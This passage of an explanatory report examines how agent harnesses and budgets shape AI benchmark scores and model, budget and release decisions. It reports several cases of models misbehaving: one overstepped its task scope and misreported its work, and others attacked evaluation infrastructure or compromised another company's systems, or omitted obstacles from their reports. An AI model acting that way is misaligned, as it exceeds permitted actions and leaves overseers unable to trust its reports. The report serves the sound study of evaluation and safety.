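# Choosing AI models, budgets and deployment policies from agent evaluations, and how the harness can mislead the choice

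## What does an agent evaluation measure, and what part does the harness play?

A language model takes in text and produces text. To repair a program or book a flight, it needs other software to send it the task, carry out the commands in its replies and return the results. The model and that software together make up an AI agent, and an agent evaluation measures how often the agent completes the tasks in a set. Companies use the results to choose which model to deploy, AI developers use them to judge whether a new model is ready for release, and governments use them to track what the technology can do. They usually see one percentage next to the name of a model.

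The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it controls: which text the model receives, which tools it may call, where the agent stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. Many sources write "scaffold" instead. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" came into use for the parts that exist before the model starts, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and some authors still reserve "harness" for the program that then runs them. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding those parts while the agent works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, uses both words for the same thing in one article.

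"Harness" can also mean the software that launches tasks and grades results, which causes more confusion. Software engineers had test harnesses before generative AI, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out, and SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the manual for a widely used coding benchmark, still uses the word in that older sense. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the "evaluation harness" from the "agent harness". A plainer name for the evaluation harness is the test runner, and it stays with the evaluator. Users deploy a system, meaning one model in one agent harness. Claude Code, for instance, is an agent harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Many models also have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they answer. This setting changes both cost and quality, so "model" properly means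 the trained model at a stated setting.

A task is one problem with a defined starting point and a criterion for success. A benchmark is a collection of tasks, and a run is one attempt by a system at one task. The success rate is the share of runs that pass. Differences between success rates are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 66% is six points, although it is also a ten per cent increase. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a bug report from an open-source Python project. With one run per task, each task accounts for 0.2 points, so a six-point lead means 30 more bugs fixed.

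### One task, from prompt to grade

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a short run that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness could have changed the result at almost every point in this run.

Before the model writes anything, the harness builds its context from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the request itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the context also includes the permissions in force, the current directory and instructions specific to the model in use. Two models in nominally the same harness can therefore start from different instructions. A missing tool or a vague description handicaps the model for the rest of the task.

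**Proposing an action.** In the first turn, Claude outputs a request to run the project's tests. In this toolkit the request is a structured tool call. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a minimal open-source harness, with a core loop of about 100 lines, that instead extracts the command from the text of the model's reply. Its only tool is the command line, and each reply must contain exactly one command. If a reply contains two, the harness rejects it and returns an error message, and the model has to try again. A model that often gets the format wrong therefore wastes steps that it would not waste in a harness with structured calls.

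**Running the tool.** The harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn it returns the contents of two files the model asked to read. In the third it applies the model's edit and reruns the tests, and all three pass. If the user's settings had blocked edits, the model would have received a rejection message and probably tried another approach or reported that it could not proceed. A slow test suite may also exceed a time limit. In mini-swe-agent, the model receives the timeout as an error and the run continues, but another harness could end the run there.

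**Keeping or trimming the history.** The model retains nothing from one call to the next beyond what the harness sends it again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write this as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)).$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state of the agent at step $t$, and $c(s_t)$ is the part of it that the harness puts into the context. The action $a_t$ is drawn at random from the model's behaviour $\pi_\theta$ given only $c(s_t)$. Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, so the input keeps growing. Once it passes a certain number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's toolkit also summarises older messages, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. This doesn't affect a run of four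 turns, but in a run with hundreds of tool calls, a summary that drops "do not change the public interface" can turn a pass into a fail.

**Stopping.** After the third turn, Claude replies with text and no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the run. The toolkit also lets the operator cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit, and the run would have failed even though the model was just as able to fix the bug. Mini-swe-agent checks its cost and step limits before every call, and it recognises completion only when a command's output begins with an agreed phrase. If a model fixes the bug but never prints the phrase, the run continues, and its cost grows, until it reaches a limit.

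**Grading.** Suppose the task belonged to a benchmark built like SWE-bench. The test runner takes the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to the codebase in an isolated container and runs the project's tests. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* counts a task as resolved if the required tests pass. It counts empty patches separately because no tests are run on them. If the harness reaches its limit and submits no changes, the result is an empty patch, even if the model was close to a solution.

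Claude's closing message that all three tests now pass does not count in this kind of grading. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent on SWE-bench also cannot see the tests that will grade it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task from the original benchmark whose hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentioned. The task itself causes that sort of failure, so changing the model or the harness would hardly help.

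### The score as a function of model, harness and budget

Zhang and colleagues list context construction, tool calls, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping, and attribute every one of them to the harness. The model supplies what happens in between. Anthropic had made the same observation about SWE-bench earlier, namely that it tests an entire agent system and not a model in isolation. So a score needs at least three arguments. For model $m$, harness $h$ and budget $b$ (the limit on tokens, money, turns or time), let

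$$S(m,h,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(m,h,b),$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the probability that a single run on task $i$ succeeds. A published result is an estimate of $S$ from a finite number of runs. Zhang and colleagues write $B(M,H)$, with the step and task limits inside the harness. It helps to keep the budget separate, because an operator can double it without touching the software.

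$S$ is the success rate on a first attempt, which many papers label pass@1. For some uses, such as agents that deal with customers, the chance of succeeding several times in a row may be more relevant. If a system succeeds in 75% of runs, the chance that three in a row succeed is $0.75^3$, or about 42%.

### How the best score can pick the wrong model

An evaluator who compares models in one harness, at one budget, picks

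$$\hat m=\arg\max_m S(m,h_{\text{test}},b_{\text{test}}).$$

The model then goes to work in another setting, $h_{\text{use}}$ and $b_{\text{use}}$. Let $V$ be the value of a system to whoever deploys it. Mis-selection occurs when some other model would have been worth more there, and the loss is

$$L=\max_m V(m,h_{\text{use}},b_{\text{use}})-V(\hat m,h_{\text{use}},b_{\text{use}}).$$

In the simplest case, $V$ is the success rate; a buyer who pays for tokens would subtract the token cost. The table below uses invented numbers, with the same tasks and budget in both columns.

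| Invented example 1 | Test harness | Deployed harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 58% | −4 points |
| Model B | 56% | 66% | +10 points |

The evaluator has only the test column and picks A, which leads there by six points. In the deployed harness, B would have scored 66 and A 58, so choosing A means 80 more failures per thousand tasks. The evaluator ran the test correctly. Both models had the same harness and tasks, and A was better under those conditions.

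Now change one cell, so that the deployed harness suits A as well as it suits B.

| Invented example 2 | Test harness | Deployed harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 72% | +10 points |
| Model B | 56% | 66% | +10 points |

The harness effect on B is as large as before, but A leads by six points in both columns, so the evaluator picks A and the loss is zero.

The reason is easy to see if one splits the score, at a given budget, into an overall mean, a part for the model, a part for the harness and a remainder for the particular pairing:

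$$S(m,h)=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}.$$

Subtract B's score from A's in the same harness, and both $\mu$ and $\beta_h$ drop out:

$$S(A,h)-S(B,h)=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+(\gamma_{Ah}-\gamma_{Bh}).$$

A change of harness can reorder the models only through the pairing term $\gamma$, the model-harness interaction, no matter how large $\beta_h$ is. In the first table A's lead goes from +6 to −8, an interaction of 14 points, and in the second the interaction is zero. An interaction can also be harmless. If A had risen to 68% and B to 66%, A's lead would have shrunk by four points, but A would still have been the right choice. The order changes only if the interaction is bigger than the lead, so narrow leads deserve the most suspicion.

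The tables show true success rates, but a real evaluator has only estimates, so luck or an unrepresentative set of tasks can also favour the wrong model. An equal lift is harmless only when choosing *between* models. A company that requires a 70% success rate before it deploys anything would reject A based on the test column of the second table, although A would have reached 72% in use.

Interactions between model and harness are plausible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harness that makes the model check its own work should help a model prone to false confidence more than a cautious one. The one-command rule in mini-swe-agent should likewise hurt a model that often makes formatting errors more than one that rarely does. Epoch AI reports differences of more than ten points on SWE-bench Verified from changing only the harness, but we cannot tell from the size of a difference how much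 of it is due to interaction.

### Three readings of one score

A score such as "Model A, 62%" can be read as a fact about the model, a measure of the field's progress, or the performance of a system that someone might deploy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these readings and argue that only the last is well defined. That seems right, provided the tested system is the one deployed. A score for model A in its developer's own harness with no spending cap is weak evidence of how model A would perform in a bank's in-house harness with a cap of two dollars per task.

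A company about to deploy an agent needs this last reading for its own harness, budget and tasks. A team that has yet to write its harness, or a funder deciding which model to back, wants to know about the model itself. For them, a score is informative only if the models would rank in the same order in a different harness. Epoch AI suggests comparing models in a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent, and cautions that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. A standard harness makes the comparison fair, but it shows how the models rank only in that harness. The test column of the first invented table was also a fair comparison, and it had the same limit.

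Governments and forecasters who track AI progress can compare models in one constant harness or in the leading products, and evaluators differ on which to use. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tests every model in Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness, instead of the developers' own harnesses. Epoch AI holds that assessing frontier capability requires leading products such as Claude Code. If the harness stays constant, a rise in scores has to come from the models, including any improvement in how well they suit that harness. A rise in scores from the leading products also includes the effect of better harnesses, which someone preparing for what AI systems will be able to do should want to count.

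A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release faces a harder question about the model itself, because users will run it in harnesses the developer did not write and at budgets the developer did not test. The developer needs to know the most that the model can do on dangerous tasks in any harness and at any budget within users' reach, roughly $\max_{h,b}S(m,h,b)$. A score from one harness at one budget gives only a lower bound on this maximum.

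## Which decisions are made on the strength of agent evaluations?

An organisation that wants to use an agent has to choose a model and decide how much the agent may spend on each task. It can choose only among models that developers have decided to release, sometimes on restricted terms. Agent evaluations inform all of these decisions, but each requires different information. Choosing between models requires a correct ranking. A ranking is not enough to set a spending limit, which depends on how many percentage points extra spending adds to the success rate. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities needs the upper bound described above.

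### Choosing a model

The most detailed evidence on how organisations choose comes from interviews. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot, between April and November 2025. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Many of the percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers because respondents could skip questions.

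Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models. Their engineers typically tried the most powerful models they could get and kept the one that worked best in their own application. Only five teams had a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. All five built their own, four of them from material such as logs and support tickets. The other 15 compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent at work.

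People do much of the evaluation. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could name several). Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review its verdicts. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to slow feedback in some kinds of work. Coding agents get quick feedback from compiling and testing their code, but a team whose agent handles insurance may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. Custom tools for each client also make a shared benchmark impractical.

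Public scores therefore seem to matter less in the final choice than the attention they get would suggest, but they may matter a good deal earlier on. Engineers who begin with "the most powerful" models must find out which ones those are, and published scores are an obvious place to look. A company could then use a leaderboard to pick a few models to try, and choose among them with its own tests.

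Published scores rarely cover the harness that such a company will use. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent software, which called the model directly. These teams may be unusual, since 61% of respondents in the survey used a third-party framework, but a company that uses a framework still chooses its own prompts, tools and limits.

A related problem appears when a better model comes out. Interviewed teams reported that their prompts, harnesses and tests had become fitted to the current model's behaviour, and that a newer model could break the workflow. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. In the notation of the previous section, months of adjustment raise the pairing term $\gamma$ for the model already in use. If a company swaps in a new model, changes nothing else and sees the success rate fall, it has tested the new model in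 a harness tuned for its predecessor, and could easily reject a model that would have been better after a week of adjustment.

*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies, in which 63% had low confidence in whether a model update improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

Neither survey supports precise claims about companies in general. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks, the teams they interviewed were concentrated in the Americas, and their fieldwork ended in 2025. They warn against reading their figures as fixed rates. The pattern still casts doubt on the idea that companies just buy whatever ranks first on a leaderboard.

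A company deciding whether to deploy an agent at all needs an absolute score as well as a ranking, because the top-ranked model may still be worse than the existing process. Only 39% of the surveyed practitioners compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

### Setting a budget

There is less public evidence on how organisations set limits. Pan and colleagues measured these limits in steps and waiting time. Of 60 respondents, 68% had agents that took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five. Limits on waiting time were much looser, as 66% of respondents could accept responses that took minutes or longer. Some interviewed teams ran requests in hourly or overnight batches.

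Teams set the tight step limits deliberately, for reasons that included the unpredictability of the agent's planning, the complexity of the problems and the need for timely answers. On a benchmark where agents work unattended for hundreds of steps, a high score may partly reflect persistence, such as recovering from a wrong turn at step 80. An agent that must stop for approval after nine steps has little chance to use that persistence.

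The interviewed teams paid for expensive models because they said the running cost was negligible compared with the value of the time saved for doctors or senior engineers. Cost mattered more for high-volume work. One team had fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on graphics processors the company already owned, and another sent simple subtasks to smaller models.

The reasoning behind these choices fits in one line. Let $v$ be the value of a completed task and $C(b)$ the average cost per task under limit $b$. Raising the limit from $b_1$ to $b_2$ pays if

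$$v\,[S(m,h,b_2)-S(m,h,b_1)]>C(b_2)-C(b_1).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the spending cap per task from $2 to $4 raises the success rate from 60% to 64% and the average cost per task by $0.90. Each additional success then costs $0.90/0.04, or $22.50. That is cheap if a failure takes up half an hour of a senior engineer's time, but expensive if the agent sorts routine emails. The calculation needs actual success rates at both caps, measured in the harness that will be used, which a ranking of models does not provide.

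The same calculation applies when choosing a level of reasoning effort, or choosing between a large and a small model from one developer. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). On an internal OpenAI test of attacks on recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%. If the gap were equally small on a company's own tasks, the larger model would be hard to justify for most of them. However, the price per token alone doesn't determine the cost of a task, because one model may use far more tokens than the other.

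### Releasing a model

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set out what must be in place before they release a model with certain capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It commits not to deploy a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards.

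A test result therefore leads to a release decision through two judgements, one about whether the model has crossed a threshold and another about whether the safeguards are good enough. Neither reduces to a pass mark. As OpenAI defined it in August 2026, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, with no human intervention;
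- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

One convincing demonstration can be strong evidence that a model meets a capability threshold. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it does not, because a test in one harness at one budget gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A threshold test can therefore go wrong when evaluators take failed attempts as proof that a model is below the threshold.

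OpenAI followed this logic with GPT-6 Astra. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary results. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI drew its conclusion from several results together. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. On this set, Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective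 sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI then released the model with different levels of access. It first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported, and planned to widen access for defensive work later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The published exploit results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. This suits a release decision, because the score should show what the model can do before safeguards restrict it. A security team looking to buy the default product would learn little from the score.

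**GPT-6.1 Astra.** In late September, OpenAI held back the next version more because of its behaviour than its capability. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also found fault with how the model reported its work to the user.

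OpenAI had already used tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

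A decision of this kind depends on the absolute rate at which a new model oversteps, not just on whether it oversteps less often than the old one, because even a low rate produces many incidents when people run an agent millions of times. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November, introduced a specialised security model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time on a test of this type, against 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, or seven violations per 10,000 instead of 551. OpenAI rated this model Critical too and offered it at first only to selected partners and security teams. The rate also depends on the harness, since an agent without permission to reach the network has fewer ways to overstep.

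OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by the threshold they relate to and lists others as informational only. The company rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. According to the card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra also reached High in AI self-improvement, the first externally released OpenAI model to do so, but Sol did not.

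GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53.5% on the browser-flaw test, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In an outside evaluation by the firm Irregular, none of the models solved the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. OpenAI still applied the Critical label, and the higher capability score led it to tighten the default restrictions so much that, by its own account, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

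Infobae reports that, according to the system card, both new models also omit obstacles from descriptions of their work more often than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and OpenAI is investigating the omissions. The release rule is public, but OpenAI has not disclosed the cut-off, so outsiders cannot tell what rate of omissions would have stopped the release.

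Evaluations now also affect what happens before a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own employees, and use by outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

### How a release test became a leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that companies and journalists long used to rank models, began as part of this kind of safety assessment. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "Medium" level for model autonomy, and a key component of it was whether a model could complete software engineering tasks by itself. OpenAI wanted to test this with SWE-bench, but some of its tasks were nearly impossible, so the benchmark underestimated models' abilities, which is dangerous in a safety test.

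OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded a task if any of them saw a serious flaw. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, in the open-source harness where it performed best, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

The same announcement gave an early measure of how much the harness could matter. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original, GPT-4's published scores ranged from 2.7% in an early harness based on document retrieval to 28.3% in one called CodeR. Both figures came from the public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, so the budgets may have differed too. Still, an evaluator with only the first harness would have concluded that GPT-4 could barely fix a bug. OpenAI inferred that a risk assessment has to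 allow for improvements other people make around a model, and that the company should repeat its evaluations even after training ends.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard entry in model announcements, where readers used it to compare models from different developers. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. Other tests checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.

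That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which it must have seen in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions from memory.

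Flawed tests lower every model's score, which could hide a dangerous capability but mostly leaves the ranking unchanged. Memorised answers raise scores, and they distort the ranking if one model has seen more of them than another. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement at the time. On its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" and notes that it significantly upgraded its own harness that same February. Part of any jump in its scores across that date may therefore come from the harness.

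### What governments ask for

The European Union's expectations of AI developers cover the harness. They are set out in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission explains that the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed there would be between five and 15 such companies when they drafted it. The wording below comes from *Safety & Security Chapter*, where the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the text.

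Companies that sign the code must test their models with "state-of-the-art" elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance. The code lists methods such as computing power during the test, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. It also sets two minimum standards. Evaluators must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model, which brings their result closer to the maximum of $S(m,h,b)$ over the harnesses and budgets within an attacker's reach. They must also match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tool access, so they need a result for $h_{\text{use}}$ too. A single benchmark run in a plain harness would rarely meet both standards.

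The developer compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance in terms of capabilities. It has to add a safety margin for, among other things, the possibility that its tests brought out too little. For a tier defined by a score $\tau$, one could write the rule as

$$\hat S(m,h_{\text{test}},b_{\text{test}})+\delta\ge\tau,$$

where $\hat S$ is the measured score and $\delta$ the margin. If the tier begins at 50% and the model scores 42%, a margin of ten points means that the developer must treat the tier as reached. The code gives no figure for $\delta$ and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk. If the developer cannot show that the risk is acceptable, it must withhold the model, restrict it or improve the safeguards, and then assess it again.

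Good elicitation takes time and money. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to look for bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. The developer must report to the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model. It may also have to update that report after release if the model gains new tools or more computing power per task, or if people integrate it into new kinds of system.

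The code lets a developer skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A harness that suits the older model better could therefore make the new one look safer than it is. The code reduces this risk by also ruling out the exemption when other known differences between the models suggest that the new one is more dangerous.

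Practice was uneven a few months after the code appeared. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared eight developers' reported practices with these requirements. They included flexible token limits in cyber tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agent tests itself, and developers include some of the results in their release documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well monitors can follow its reasoning. AISI also tests models' capabilities, and the results can lead to public warnings.

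AISI spent five months building one such test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It expected no model released in 2026 to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI tested the OpenAI models without the guardrails of the public versions and stressed that the results show only their minimum capabilities.

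A minimum estimate of Astra's ability was enough for this decision. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, told organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A better harness or a larger budget could only have strengthened the case for that advice. If Astra had failed all 12 attempts, the test would have been poor grounds for telling anyone that their network was safe.

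## How much do results change when only the harness changes?

An experimenter can test directly whether a better harness would have changed a result by running the same model on the same tasks with a different harness and comparing the scores. The difference estimates $S(m,h_2,b)-S(m,h_1,b)$ for one model $m$ at one budget $b$. Several researchers ran such experiments in 2026, and their estimates range from no measurable difference to 28 percentage points.

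### Experiments with large effects

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model thinks, acts, reads the result and repeats. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model writes a plan, carries it out and judges the answer, which it can send back for more work. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a full plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each combination of model and harness attempted each question three times. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting the data.

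On the 86 harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude runs that failed because Anthropic's API returned an unexpected error code, which happened only in the two planning harnesses. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, Opus drops to 70% in the planner-actor-rater harness and the gap shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them may overstate that harness's accuracy, because the error tended to occur in runs so long that the software had begun to trim the context, and those runs were probably on the harder questions. With a working API, the gap would probably have been between 14 and 28 points.

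The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder questions, again without the failed runs. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
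| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

As the last column shows, ReAct had different tools from the other two harnesses, with an interactive web browser instead of web search and no text editor. The 28-point difference is still a harness effect, but we cannot tell how much of it came from planning and rating. Opus's scores differ by only one point between the two harnesses with identical tools.

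Starace also switched off every model's reasoning setting to save money, contrary to the registered plan. A harness that makes the model plan should help most when the model cannot reason before it answers, so these gaps may be larger than most users would see.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a smaller change and also found a large effect. It compared two configurations of one coding harness, Yuj, on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6. In the plain configuration, the model sees the whole conversation at every step. When the conversation no longer fits in the context window, the run ends, even if the patch is incomplete.

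The modified configuration shortens old tool results once the prompt fills half the context window. It leaves the four newest results complete and cuts each older one to its beginning and end, with the permitted length halving as the result's age doubles. In one run, the harness cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters. It shortens results by fixed rules, without using a model to summarize them, and keeps the full record elsewhere.

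The harness also checks for signs that the model is stuck, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. When it finds one, the harness sends the model a standard message telling it to try something different. A few other safeguards correct predictable mistakes, for example by putting a test command into the expected form.

With a window of 20,480 tokens and a limit of eight minutes per task, the modified harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, or from 25% to 43% of the tasks. It solved 34 tasks that the plain harness did not, and failed to solve only five that the plain harness did. With larger windows, the advantage shrank and then disappeared.

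| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain harness | Solved, modified harness |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Lewis ran these comparisons at different times, so the differences within each row are more reliable than the trend down the table. Still, the plain harness solved more tasks in the largest window than the modified one did in the smallest, so using a bigger window is the better first step for anyone who can.

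The effect in the small window also appeared in models other than Qwen3.6. With the same settings, solutions rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 16 to 25 for Nemotron and from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, chosen because they require a lot of reading, Qwen3.6 went from 31 solutions to 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens.

Each configuration had only one run per task, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of shortening from the effect of the messages about stalled work. The modified harness also used about twice as many model turns in the smallest window (6,517 against 3,280), since the plain runs often stopped early. At equal cost, the plain harness could have used more turns, perhaps for a second attempt.

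### Experiments with small average differences

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, once each. Success rates hardly differed, but token counts did. The figures below are tokens per solved task, including tokens used in failed attempts.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
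|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The largest gap in success rates is eight percentage points, or four tasks. True differences from 0 to 18 points fit the data reasonably well (95% interval).

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with either model, but that ratio is somewhat doubtful. With Qwen, Goose's count works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns. Those 750 tokens would have to cover the instructions, the history and the reply. OpenCode's count is about 26,000 per turn. Vats and Golev used a single total reported by Goose, but added up prompt, output and cached tokens for the other two harnesses. They say the ratio is robust, but list accounting differences among its likely causes.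 The ratio between OpenHands and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, is 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

The harnesses also tended to fail differently, whichever model they ran. OpenHands was more likely to submit a plausible but wrong solution, while OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. Goose often stopped when it was stuck. For someone who has to check an agent's work, how it fails could matter more than a few points of success rate.

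Vendors suggest that a model works best in its developer's own harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent toolkit and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same models in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with many providers. The 80 tasks came from private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every task twice.

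| Model | Own harness | Neutral harness | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
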